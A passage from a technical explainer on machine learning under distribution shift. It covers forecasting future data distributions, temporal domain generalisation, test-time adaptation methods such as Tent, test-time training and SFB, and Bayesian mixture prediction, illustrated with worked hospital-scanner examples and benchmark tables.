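4. If necessary, generate a sample that matches the predicted summary.

The averages are simple if masses are either irregular or regular, because the two shares describe the whole distribution. Suppose 40%, 60% and 70% of masses are irregular in three successive months. The summaries are (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.3). The third equals −0.5 times the first plus 1.5 times the second. Since A is linear and moves every summary forward by a month, the fourth must equal −0.5 times the second plus 1.5 times the third:

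−0.5 × 0.6 + 1.5 × 0.7 = 0.75.

So the forecast is that 75% of masses will be irregular. The negative weight makes this possible, because an ordinary average of past months could never exceed 70%. We can also attach the same weights to the individual cases from those months. If those cases have diagnoses, this produces a weighted training set for a month that has not happened yet.

A linear rule can also predict an impossible value, such as a share of 110% after shares of 50%, 70% and 90%. Lampert notes that the predicted summary may not correspond to any real distribution. The optional last step then finds a sample that comes close to that summary.

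He bounds the forecasting error by the sum of three parts. The first comes from estimating the latest distribution from a finite sample, and the second comes from errors in the learned rule. Both shrink with more data, provided that the true rule is one the algorithm can learn. The third is the new random change in the coming month, which no amount of past data can remove.

Without diagnoses, the method predicts only P(x), and what this implies for y depends on what stays fixed. Suppose the second month was the labelled source in the earlier hospital example, where 60% of masses were also irregular. A forecast of 75% irregular masses then implies a malignant share of 75% under label shift but only 59.4% under covariate shift.

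Data can also move without changing P(x). Lampert describes particles spread evenly around a centre and rotating at a constant speed. The distribution looks the same at every moment, so his method would learn that nothing changes. If the particles in one half of the circle had label 1 and the others label 0, the boundary between the labels would rotate without changing the distribution of the unlabelled data. Following individual particles would reveal the rotation, but in many applications each case appears only once.

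### Forecasting the model

Another approach predicts the model instead of the data. In temporal domain generalisation, an algorithm trains on labelled data from past periods and prepares a model for a future one. With labels, the scanner's boundaries over the first three months after the source would be 1, 2 and 3, so a straight-line forecast gives 4 before any data arrive from the fourth month. A modern network has millions or billions of parameters, and recent methods differ mainly in how they reduce the number of values to forecast.

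In *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) train a model on all past periods and then fine-tune a copy for each one. They find the few directions in which the copies differ most, forecast a future position along those directions, and average the copies, giving more weight to those closest to that position. This method, TEA, never uses negative weights, so in the scanner example it could place the boundary no further than 3. That boundary still separates readings of 2 and 6 but would fail a few months later.

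The table gives average accuracy over several future periods. Gradient interpolation trains a model to change smoothly with time, and DiWA averages several models without using time.

| Data | Pooling | Gradient interpolation | DiWA | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook photographs | 88.5% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 96.0% |
| Rotated digits | 92.1% | 91.0% | 92.1% | 94.5% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 59.8% | 50.8% | 60.8% | 62.5% |
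| Photographs, 10 categories (CLEAR-10) | 81.2% | 71.3% | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| Photographs, 100 categories (CLEAR-100) | 63.2% | 51.1% | 64.7% | 67.0% |
| News headlines (HuffPost) | 71.5% | 66.3% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

Gradient interpolation is best on the yearbook but worse than pooling everywhere else. TEA beats DiWA by 0.6 to 2.4 points, so using time seems to help a little more than averaging models alone. The headline claim for TEA, an improvement of up to 69%, matches its relative gain over an older temporal method on CLEAR-100. In the next period, TEA reached 67.4% and the older method 39.8%, but pooling reached 63.9%.

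Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, reduce the forecast to a small matrix. They write the change to a pretrained network's weights at time t as

ΔW(t) = B F_t A,

where B and A are the same at all times and only the small matrix F_t changes. Sharing B and A matters because separate fine-tuning runs can describe similar changes in unrelated coordinates, and a forecaster would mistake the difference in coordinates for movement. The method ranked first in 14 of 15 combinations of data set and network, in a comparison with eight others that included TEA.

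One of its tests was the rotating two-moons problem, in which two interlocking crescents turn over time. After training on 15 labelled periods, a network with 8 billion parameters was over 97% accurate in future periods. In the standard version of the method, F_t is the exponential of t times a learned matrix. In two dimensions, this formula can represent a rotation at constant speed exactly, so the method suits this problem unusually well. On real data, which are a harder test, the method did best in nine of ten settings.

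Many real changes recur, which a smooth trend cannot capture. *FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models the path of the parameters as a sum of components that can grow, decay or oscillate, and allows gaps of any length between observations. The method gives less weight to rapid fluctuations, because a model fitted to one short period also reflects chance features of that period's sample. The paper reports the best results on several benchmarks and proves that errors in a component's estimated growth rate matter more the further ahead one predicts. For example, a component that grows by 5% per step reaches 1.63 times its original size after ten steps, but an estimate of 10% would predict 2.59 times.

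All of these methods need past labels to fit the sequence of models they extend. Gradual self-training could produce this sequence using pseudo-labels instead. For the scanner, this gives the same boundaries of 1, 2 and 3 and the same forecast of 4. But errors in the pseudo-labels carry over to the forecast. If the scanner's steps had been 2.5, self-training would have failed in the first month, and the later models would contain no useful trend.

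### Extrapolating to new combinations

Movement need not happen in time. In the gene experiments described earlier, the aim is to predict the effect of a combination of perturbations (genes switched on or off) that biologists have not tried. The model of von Kügelgen and colleagues can be written as

z = z₀ + Wa, x = f(z, noise).

The list a records which perturbations a cell received, W gives their effects on the hidden factors, and z₀ is the cell's hidden state without them. The effects add up in the hidden factors but not necessarily in the measurements. Suppose there is one hidden factor z, the measurement is x = 2^z, and the median untreated cell has z = 0. If one perturbation adds 1 to z and another adds 2, the median measurement is 1 without treatment, 2 after the first perturbation alone, 4 after the second alone, and 2³ = 8 after both. Adding the separate effects on x, which are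 1 and 3, to the untreated median would give 5.

The extrapolation theorem assumes the earlier conditions for identifying the factors up to a rotation, with a smooth, invertible, noise-free f. If the new list a, expressed relative to a reference condition, is a weighted sum of the training lists expressed the same way, then the training distributions completely determine the new distribution. The unknown rotation of the factors doesn't affect the predicted measurements.

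The condition applies to the lists, not to the hidden effects. Suppose the training data contain untreated cells and cells that received only A or only B, which shift two factors by (1, 0) and (0, 1). The effect of combining A and B is then predictable. A new perturbation C may have the same effect as A and B together, but no weighted sum of the lists for A and B gives a list with only C in it, so the theorem can't be used to predict C's effect. Outside knowledge can make such predictions possible. If biologists can describe another perturbation as equivalent to A plus 0.2 times B, for instance, its predicted shift is (1, 0.2).

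With a single hidden factor, *a* could also be the number of months since the source. Two months of data would then determine every later month, since any number is a multiple of 1. This extrapolation relies mostly on the assumption that each month adds the same shift.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues estimate the model by training an autoencoder on pairs of environments. It encodes cells from one environment, adds the difference between the two environments' perturbation effects, and decodes the result into simulated cells. Training matches the distribution of the simulated cells to that of the real cells in the other environment. No cell has to appear in both environments, which is essential because measuring a cell destroys it.

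Simulations showed a limit that the theorem does not cover. In one test, the new combination moved the hidden factors to a region that another training perturbation had already reached, and the predictions were accurate. In another, it moved them mostly outside the regions covered by the training data. The method still placed the new cells correctly in the hidden space, but the decoder had not been trained on cells from there, and its output did not fully match the true distribution.

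On real data from about 88,600 leukaemia cells with 236 perturbations, the method only matched its linear version. Measurement noise may have hidden any curvature in f.

### What a law of movement requires

A law has to be more specific than "the future resembles the past". Suppose again that the share of irregular masses is 40%, 60% and 70% over three months. The law could be that the share moves half of the remaining distance to 80% each month, or that it follows a six-month cycle.

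| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levelling off at 80% | 40% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 77.5% | 78.75% |
| Six-month cycle | 40% | 60% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

Both laws fit the first three months perfectly. By month six, under the label shift assumption used earlier, they imply malignant shares of 81% and 17%. The hospital can tell them apart by waiting for another month of unlabelled scans. With 1,000 scans in the fourth month, the standard error of the malignant share is about 1.4 points, and the two laws' predictions for that month differ by 5 points. But other laws, including a cycle that lasts a year, will fit all four months equally well.

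The number of transitions needed depends on how flexible the rule is. Two were enough to determine Lampert's rule for a distribution described by two shares. With 100 shares and no further restrictions, it would take 100 transitions, and with only a short history, regularisation would determine most of the rule. An algorithm also cannot learn a yearly cycle from six months of data unless its designer has specified that there is one.

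Some movement follows no trend or cycle. *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) studies how much weight each past month should have in training when shifts consist of many small random changes. If batches are small, so that sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If batches are large and each month's random change depends only on the previous month's, the newest data should get the most weight. With a correlation of 0.6 between successive months and a history of four months, the weights are 0.7 for the latest month and 0.1 for each of the others. Under a slightly more complex process, each month gets a small equal share of the weight, and the rest declines steadily with age.

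Under their model, random changes disturb the average of every function of x and y by an amount that depends on the function's variance and a factor shared by all functions. An algorithm can therefore use unlabelled data to choose the weights, by testing which mixture of past months best predicts the average inputs of the next month, although it still needs past labels to train the predictor. This relies on an explicit assumption that shifts in P(x) and P(y | x) are linked, which would fail if diagnostic criteria changed while the scans stayed the same.

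Every method that tracks or forecasts labels from unlabelled data needs a link of this kind. Gradual self-training, for example, assumes a limit on how far each class moves in one step.

### When the model causes the shift

A deployed model can change the data it will receive, which is called performative prediction. Suppose a bank gives loans to applicants who score above a cut-off. Initially, people who will default score −2, people who will repay score 2, and the cut-off is 0. Applicants then raise their scores above these original levels by 1 point plus half the current cut-off. All scores first rise by 1, so the bank moves its cut-off to the new midpoint, 1. Scores are then 1.5 above their original levels, so the cut-off moves to 1.5, then to 1.75, and so on, approaching 2.

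If applicants instead raise their scores by 1 plus 1.5 times the cut-off, the cut-off moves to 1, then 2.5, then 4.75, and never converges. A bank that relied on pseudo-labels could no longer track the shift at the third step, because that step is 2.25 and the margin is only 2.

A history of unlabelled scores may not be enough to tell which case applies. Scores rise by 1 in both cases as long as the bank keeps its cut-off at 0. The difference appears only after the bank changes the cut-off, so a law learned under one model may stop holding when a new model replaces that one.

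## Adapting to a new environment from its unlabelled inputs

When a model is deployed at a new hospital, every batch of scans contains information about that hospital's P(x) that was not available during training. Test-time adaptation uses this information to adjust the model during deployment. Often the model's source data is unavailable, which rules out methods that need it, such as importance weighting.

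A batch helps most when the same input needs different labels in different environments. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". A fixed classifier has to give the same answer for every writer, so it is wrong for some of them. But a Stanford AI Lab post about the same work explains that if a writer's other 2s have no loops, the character is more likely to be an "a". The writer's unlabelled characters are enough to show this.

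A predictor that adapts to a new environment from its unlabelled inputs depends on both the input and the distribution it came from, as in marginal transfer learning. Zhang and colleagues note that knowing the distribution doesn't help if P(x) and P(y | x) vary independently between environments. Every method of adaptation therefore assumes some link between them.

### Re-estimating normalisation statistics

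Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each of the features that the network computes:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β.

Here μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and the network learns γ and β in training. An ordinary network keeps using the source values of μ and σ. The simplest form of adaptation replaces them with values from the test batch.

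In the earlier scanner example, benign masses had an average brightness of 100 and malignant ones 120, and a new scanner added 15 to both. If the classes are equally common, the batch mean rises from 110 to 125. Subtracting each scanner's batch mean from its own images removes the offset, leaving class averages of −10 and 10 for both scanners.

The method works only if the classes are as common in the new batch as they were at the source. Suppose brightness has a standard deviation of 5 within each class. A cut-off halfway between the classes then misclassifies 2.3% of masses. If only 10% of the batch is malignant, the batch mean is just 2 above the benign average, and a cut-off there flags 34% of benign masses. The same error occurs even if the scanner has not changed, because the method treats any change in the mean as an offset.

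Small batches add random error to the estimates. When the classes are equally common, the standard error of the mean is 1.4 for 64 masses but 5.6 for four, which is more than half the distance from either class to the cut-off. *TTN* (2023) reports that plain re-estimation lost accuracy as batches became small in segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) uses the source statistics as a prior, so a small batch moves the estimates only part of the way from those statistics towards its own.

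### Minimising entropy

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, also adjust γ and β, by making the model's predictions more confident. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c, summed over the classes c,

which is 0 when one class has all the probability. With two classes it is 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction and 0.33 for a 90–10 one. Their method, Tent, repeats four steps:

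1. Compute μ and σ from the current batch.
2. Make predictions for the batch.
3. Work out how the average entropy would change with each γ and β, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters.
4. Move them slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, and go on to the next batch.

The table gives error rates at the highest severity of corruption in CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which are sets of small photographs with added noise, blur and other distortions.

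| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 40.8% | 67.2% |
| New normalisation statistics only | 17.3% | 42.6% |
| Training on confident pseudo-labels | 15.7% | 41.2% |
| Tent | 14.3% | 37.3% |

New statistics account for most of the improvement on both sets. These sets also favour the method, because corrupting the images changes neither their labels nor how common each class is.

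Entropy can serve as a guide because Wang and colleagues found that confident predictions on corrupted images were more often correct. Minimising it also tends to move a boundary away from the inputs, into a gap between clusters. To see this, return to the ageing scanner, with source readings of −2 for benign masses and 2 for malignant ones. Let the model be

P(malignant) = 1/(1 + e^−(x − b)),

and adapt only the boundary b, which starts at 0. After the scanner adds 1, the readings are −1 and 3.

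| Boundary b | Predictions | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All correct | 0.387 |
| 1 | All correct | 0.365 |
| −5 | All malignant | 0.047 |

Small steps from 0 lead to 1, the midpoint between the classes. But the entropy is much lower at −5, where the model confidently labels every mass malignant, a failure known as collapse.

Whether adaptation ends in collapse depends on where it starts. If the scanner adds 1.8, the readings are −0.2 and 3.8, and the boundary at 0 still classifies every mass correctly. Lowering b reduces the entropy for malignant masses at a rate of 0.081 and raises it for benign masses at a rate of 0.050. The boundary therefore moves down past the benign masses, and the classifier labels them all malignant. Gradual self-training with definite pseudo-labels would have moved the boundary up to 1.8.

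Tent failed on a difficult shift. A network trained on handwritten digits had an error rate of 71.3% on photographs of house numbers, and Tent raised this to 79.8%. A method that trained on source and target images together reached 38.7%. In the opposite direction, from house numbers to handwritten digits, Tent reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. This fits *ZeroSiam* (2025), which later observed that collapse is a greater risk when the original model is weak. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which deals with medical images, traces the failure to shifts that merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Minimising entropy then reinforces the wrong grouping.

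Entropy can also fall without any useful learning. *ZeroSiam* describes a network that lowers it just by scaling up its outputs. Multiplying the log odds of a 60–40 prediction by ten turns it into a 98–2 prediction, but the chosen class stays the same.

One remedy penalises predicted class frequencies that depart from a reference distribution r. *CAMA* (2026) analyses the worst case, in which every input in the batch gets the same prediction p, so that the loss is

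H(p) + λ KL(p ‖ r),

where KL measures how far p is from r. With two equally common classes in r, the KL term equals log 2 − H(p), and the loss becomes (1 − λ)H(p) plus a constant. If λ is below 1, the minimum puts everything in one class. If λ is above 1, the minimum is an even split. The penalty prevents collapse, but if r is wrong for the new hospital, it pulls the predictions towards the wrong frequencies.

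*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) uses two other remedies, updating the model only on low-entropy inputs and favouring parameters around which the entropy changes little. In the 1.8 example, filtering out high-entropy inputs would drop the benign masses, which have the highest entropy, and leave only malignant ones to learn from. That would push the boundary the wrong way even faster, so filtering is safe only if the inputs the model is confident about represent all the classes.

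### Training on a task with free labels

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, adapt the network through a second task that needs no human labels. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and train the network to predict the angle:

1. On source images, train a network with shared lower layers and two branches, one for recognising objects and one for predicting rotation.
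2. For each test image, take ten gradient steps on the rotation task, using randomly cropped and flipped copies of that image.
3. Classify the image with the updated shared layers.
4. Discard the update before the next image.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the update, which makes sense if the images come from one distribution or a slowly changing one. Neither version needs a batch of different images.

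On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set that resembles CIFAR-10, the error was 17.4% for an ordinary network and 16.7% for one trained on both tasks but fixed at test time. Test-time training reduced it to 15.9%. On corrupted images, the online version beat a domain adaptation method on 13 of 15 corruption types, although that method had all the unlabelled test images during training. Sun and colleagues suggest that the online version did better because it didn't have to stay accurate on the source distribution and could specialise in the current images.

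The rotation task helps if learning it moves the shared layers in a direction that also improves object recognition. For example, suppose both tasks use one shared number, a = 1, as their prediction, and the free label is 1.5, so that a training step moves a to 1.25. The squared error on the main task then falls from 1 to 0.56 if the unknown true label is 2, but rises from 1 to 1.56 if it is 0. Sun and colleagues prove more generally that, for smooth convex losses, a small enough step helps whenever the gradients of the two losses are sufficiently aligned. Across 75 corrupted test sets, this alignment had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement in accuracy. Measuring the alignment requires true labels, so a hospital without diagnoses could not check it.

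On video frames, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left it at 70.2% on aeroplanes, for which the second task, predicting an image's rotation, was a poor match. Many aeroplane images had black margins that revealed the rotation, and a plane in an empty sky often has no obvious right way up. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation prediction with reconstructing hidden parts of an image.

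### Practising adaptation during training

Entropy and rotation are tasks that a designer hopes will match the real one. With labels from several environments, an algorithm can instead learn which adjustments work. Zhang and colleagues call this adaptive risk minimisation, or ARM. It trains a prediction model together with an adaptation model, which turns a batch of inputs into new parameters for the prediction model:

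1. Choose one training environment and draw a batch from it.
2. Adapt the prediction model using only the inputs in the batch.
3. Use the labels to measure the adapted model's loss on the same batch.
4. Change both models to reduce that loss, and repeat with another environment.

Only the adaptation and prediction steps are used at test time. The adaptation model can be a network that summarises the batch, a learned loss for the prediction model to minimise, or ordinary batch normalisation. In the batch normalisation version, each training batch comes from a single environment, so the network learns to predict from inputs normalised by that environment's statistics.

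The table gives accuracy in the worst test environment. The handwriting comes from 35 new writers, and most of the corruptions in the two corrupted sets are of types not used in training.

| Data | Pooling | New normalisation statistics | Test-time training | ARM with normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 74.3% | 75.1% | 81.1% | 82.8% |
| Handwriting | 62.9% | 66.9% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
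| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 49.6% | 62.5% | 66.6% | 71.1% |
| Corrupted Tiny ImageNet | 19.3% | 23.9% | 19.7% | 27.7% |

The gains in average accuracy were smaller. On handwriting, for example, ARM averaged 85.7% and test-time training 83.4%. The version that summarises the batch did best on the rotated digits, with 88.7% accuracy in the worst environment. This fell to 78.2% when its practice batches mixed several environments, so the environment labels contributed much of the benefit.

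ARM can adapt to inputs that arrive one at a time. In this setting, models trained with batches of 50 came close to their full accuracy after seeing 10 rotated digits or 25 Tiny ImageNet images.

Practice can also expose a harmful adjustment. If the training hospitals differ in their share of malignant masses, training on their labels penalises a rule that removes every change in average brightness. If they all have the same share, training does not penalise that rule, even though it can fail at a hospital with a different share.

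### Relearning an unstable feature

Methods such as IRM discard features whose relation to the label varies. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, show how an algorithm can relearn that relation in a new environment and use it, without any labels from there. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting (SFB), uses predictions from stable features as pseudo-labels for unstable ones. If x_S stands for the stable features and x_U for the unstable ones, the guarantee has three conditions:

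- P(y | x_S) is the same in every environment.
- Within each environment, x_S and x_U are independent given the label.
- x_S helps to predict the label in the new environment, however slightly.

Shape and colour satisfy all three in the coloured digits. SFB first pseudo-labels every new image from its shape, then fits a classifier that predicts these pseudo-labels from colour. That classifier inherits the errors in the pseudo-labels, so SFB corrects it.

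Let a₁ be the share of true 1s with the correct pseudo-label ŷ, and a₀ the same share for true 0s. Because shape and colour are independent given the label, these shares are the same for red digits as for green ones. Therefore

P(ŷ = 1 | x_U) = a₁ P(y = 1 | x_U) + (1 − a₀) P(y = 0 | x_U),

which rearranges to

P(y = 1 | x_U) = (P(ŷ = 1 | x_U) − (1 − a₀)) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1).

In the test environment, the pseudo-labels are right 75% of the time in each class, and 30% of red digits have pseudo-label 1. By the label-shift formula used for the malignant share, the true share of 1s among red digits is therefore (0.30 − 0.25)/0.50 = 10%. This matches a direct count. If 10 of 100 red digits are true 1s and 90 are true 0s, then on average 7.5 of the 1s and 22.5 of the 0s get pseudo-label 1, which makes 30.

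The algorithm can estimate a₀ and a₁ without new labels if the stable classifier is calibrated, meaning that 75% of the images it gives a 75% probability of being a 1 are 1s. Eastwood and colleagues use these probabilities directly, counting each such image as three quarters of a 1 and one quarter of a 0. This is equivalent to drawing each pseudo-label at random with these probabilities, so the pseudo-labels are right only 62.5% of the time. Then 40% of the red digits count as 1s, and the formula again gives (0.40 − 0.375)/0.25 = 10%.

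The last step combines the two predictions. If odds means p/(1 − p), then

combined odds = odds from x_S × odds from x_U / overall odds of label 1.

For a red digit with the shape of a high number, shape gives odds of 3 for label 1 and colour gives odds of 1/9. The overall odds of label 1 are 1, so the combined odds are 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, a probability of 25%. SFB therefore predicts 0, even though shape alone favours 1.

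The colour classifier is now right 90% of the time, although it was trained on pseudo-labels that were right only 75% of the time. This is possible because, among digits with the same true label, the pseudo-label errors do not depend on colour. The errors therefore change the rates for red and green digits in a known way, which the correction reverses. A weaker stable predictor only increases the amount of data needed. Estimating the 10% rate with a standard error of 5 points takes 36 red digits with true labels, about 340 with pseudo-labels that are 75% accurate, and 250,000 with pseudo-labels that are 51% accurate.

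### What the experiments show

Eastwood and colleagues varied how often colour predicted the correct label in the test environment. In the table, "self-training" means the network retrained all its layers on its own pseudo-labels without correction.

| Method | Colour right 90% of the time | Colour right 50% | Colour right 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 88.5% | 52.5% | 16.4% |
| Pooling with self-training | 90.0% | 50.1% | 9.9% |
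| IRM | 70.3% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| IRM with self-training | 89.4% | 63.5% | 87.2% |
| SFB | 90.5% | 69.2% | 88.7% |

Self-training made the pooled network rely even more on colour, so it failed badly where the relationship between colour and label had reversed. This failure is harder to notice than collapse because half the images are red, so the predicted classes stay balanced. Self-training from IRM worked well when colour was informative but lost more than six points when it was not. SFB avoided most of that loss.

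In a separate comparison of SFB's components, one round of adaptation gave 78.0% without the correction and 83.4% with it. Calibrating the stable classifier raised this to 84.9%, and repeating the pseudo-labelling for five rounds raised it to 88.7%. Adapting with true labels gave 89.0%. However, the experimenters chose the training settings for the coloured-digit networks using labelled images from the test environment, a practice Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject.

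Results on real images were more modest. On PACS, adaptation added between 2.1 and 2.9 points in each environment. On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a new hospital, adaptation raised SFB from 89.8% to 90.3%, compared with 90.2% for both pooling and IRM. The difference is well within the uncertainty. Eastwood and colleagues argue that SFB can help only where enforcing stability helps. Better tuning had a much larger effect on Camelyon17, with a lower learning rate and earlier stopping raising pooling and IRM from about 70% to about 90%.

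### What labels had to establish first

SFB needs no labels from the new environment, but its training needs labelled data from several earlier ones, which the unlabelled batch cannot replace. The training adds two penalties to the usual loss. One, such as IRM's, favours stable features, and the other discourages dependence between stable and unstable features given the label.

Suppose someone had wrongly chosen colour as the stable feature, with the 90% reliability it had in one training environment. In the target environment, 30% of the digits with a high shape would be red and so get pseudo-label 1. The correction would then estimate that (0.30 − 0.10)/0.80 = 25% of those digits have label 1. SFB would treat shape as having reversed, which is consistent with the unlabelled digits, and would get 90% of the images wrong by following colour.

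It also matters that the stable and unstable features are independent given the label. Adapting an example from Eastwood and colleagues, suppose half of all masses are spiky and half are bright, independently of each other. In one world only the spiky, bright masses are malignant, and in another only the spiky, dark ones are. In both worlds, half of the spiky masses and none of the smooth ones are malignant, so an algorithm cannot tell from outlines and unlabelled scans whether bright masses are more or less likely to be malignant. The method can still work when the condition is violated. In a simulation where the stable feature directly influenced the unstable one, SFB reached 88.6% accuracy, compared with 69.6% for IRM.

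Some violations can be detected because they produce impossible rates. For example, if only 20% of red digits had pseudo-label 1, the correction would give a rate of −10%. SFB replaces negative rates with zero, so users have to check the rates before that step to detect these violations.

### Batch size, drift and tuning

Wang and colleagues shuffled their test images and used batches of 64 or 128, but a clinic may receive only a few scans at a time, or a whole morning of scans from patients with the same condition. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) tested Tent in a network that normalises each image separately, so poor batch statistics could not affect the results. Performance still varied considerably between batch sizes of 1 and 16, but much less between 16 and 128.

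Varying the batch size can increase error even when the batches are fairly large. In *Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation by Synergizing Active Learning and Model Selection* (2024), Tent's error on CIFAR-10-C was 27.77% with batches of 200 and 35.89% when the size varied at random between 50 and 200. With human labels for some test images, used in part to help choose Tent's settings, the errors were 15.87% and 16.39%. A hospital that can obtain diagnoses for a few of its images may therefore gain more from them than from a better unsupervised method.

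Repeated adaptation can also drift, as gradual self-training can. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) notes that errors may accumulate when a method minimises entropy. In the scanner example, once the boundary has passed the benign masses, every later batch pushes it further in the same direction. Resetting the model to its original parameters limits the damage but discards what it has learned. Sun and colleagues' online version benefited from keeping its updates, and its accuracy on corrupted images was still rising towards the end of a stream of 50,000. But the images came in random order from a single distribution, so the experiment did not test a sudden change.

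All these methods have settings that nobody can tune directly without target labels. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that performance depended crucially on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, and that well-tuned simple methods could match sophisticated ones. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared ways of choosing settings without labels and found that the resulting ranking of methods could differ from the ranking when settings were chosen using test labels. A published ranking that relied on test labels may therefore not hold for a hospital that has no labels.

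Recent work has made some methods less sensitive to batch size, though the gains can be small. The method in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, from 41.8% to about 43.5% with batches of any size from 1 to 128.

Speed also matters. *Tempora* (2026) evaluates nine methods under time pressure on corrupted ImageNet photographs. It bases its time limit on 39.9 milliseconds per batch, and prediction without adaptation already takes about 38.7. Six of the nine methods compute gradients, which adds work to every batch. The evaluation still draws each batch at random and resets the model between corruptions, so it does not measure the effects of unbalanced batches or drift from one corruption to the next.

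## What pretraining on varied unlabelled data learns about shift

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model after its data have changed. A more ambitious approach is to train a model on many changing sequences from the start, so that it learns to account for change. Researchers call this pretraining when it comes before training on a particular task. It is the strongest case for learning about shift without labels, because much of it needs no labels and its theory doesn't assume that all the data come from one distribution.

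### A predictor that expects change

A predictor can work through a long sequence, such as all of a hospital's scans in order, and assign probabilities to the possibilities for each item before it arrives. If it gave probability p to the item that arrived, its log loss on that item is log₂(1/p) bits. The loss is 1 bit if p was 50% and 2 bits if p was 25%.

Now take a list of candidate laws, each of which gives a probability to every possible sequence. One law might keep the share of irregular masses constant, another might make it rise and fall with the seasons, and another might make it jump whenever the hospital buys a scanner. Give each law ν a prior weight w_ν, with weights that sum to 1, and predict with the weighted average, called a mixture:

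ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), summed over the candidate laws,

where x is the whole sequence so far. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, derives the mixture's main guarantee from one observation. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

ξ(x) ≥ w_ν ν(x).

Inverting both sides and taking logarithms gives

log₂(1/ξ(x)) ≤ log₂(1/ν(x)) + log₂(1/w_ν).

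The losses on successive items add up to the loss on the whole sequence, so the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best candidate law by at most log₂(1/w_ν). With 1,024 equally likely laws, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. If the laws make definite predictions and one of them is always right, the mixture's best guess can be wrong at most ten times. Each wrong guess means the mixture gave the correct item a probability of at most one half, which adds at least 1 bit to its loss.

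Hutter does not assume that the items are independent, that they share a distribution, or that the process stays the same over time. A shift needs no special treatment, because a law that includes the shift is one of the candidates.

The earlier hospital, whose share of irregular masses was either levelling off or following a six-month cycle, shows how this works. A mixture with equal weights does not have to choose, and in total it loses at most 1 bit more than the correct law. If the share is in fact levelling off, the laws predict 75% and 70% for the fourth month, so each scan gives on average

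0.75 log₂(0.75/0.70) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.30) ≈ 0.009 bits

of evidence for the correct law. A thousand scans give about 9 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 500 to 1.

The list of laws can also be infinite. If the laws have d continuous parameters, the extra loss after n items grows like (d/2) log₂ n, so an unknown share adds about 10 bits after a million scans. Ray Solomonoff's version, which Hutter defends, includes every computable law and gives each a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The extra loss is then at most about K bits. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, the only remaining assumption is that some computable law generates the data. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, so it is an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

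### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. Suppose all 1,024 laws make the same predictions until the hospital replaces its scanner. One law then predicts that bright masses will appear dark, and the other 1,023 predict no change. If the brightness reverses, the mixture gave this outcome a probability of 1/1,024, and it loses all 10 bits on the first scan after the shift. Decades of earlier scans would not have helped, because every law predicted them equally well. Hutter therefore calls the available bounds on single predictions weak.

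The guarantee is also relative to the best law on the list. If every law keeps the share of irregular masses constant and the real share rises, the mixture predicts about as well as the law with the best constant share, which may still predict poorly. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* also assumes that predictions do not influence what happens next. This assumption would not hold for the bank whose cut-off changed its applicants' scores.

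The most important limit concerns labels. Hutter treats classification as prediction in a sequence x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., where each label appears after its input, so the bound covers the labels as part of the sequence. We can see what happens when the labels are missing by giving the outline world and the brightness world from earlier equal weights and using the mixture to diagnose the 100 target masses.

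If a biopsy result arrives after each prediction, the mixture gives the first diagnosis a probability of 50% and loses 1 bit. The result shows which world is real, so the mixture loses nothing on the other 99 diagnoses. If no results arrive, it gives each of the 100 diagnoses a probability of 50% and loses 100 bits. The scans cannot change the mixture's weights because they are equally probable in both worlds. Training on unlabelled scans therefore gives a guarantee about future scans but not about diagnoses.

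### Neural networks as mixtures

A neural network has no explicit list of laws, but its training data can play the same role. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) consider training on many sequences, each from a randomly chosen environment. The training data then come from a mixture of environments, each weighted by how often it occurs in training. That mixture is the only predictor that minimises expected log loss. A network can approximate the mixture if it has a memory of earlier items and enough flexibility, and if training finds the right parameters.

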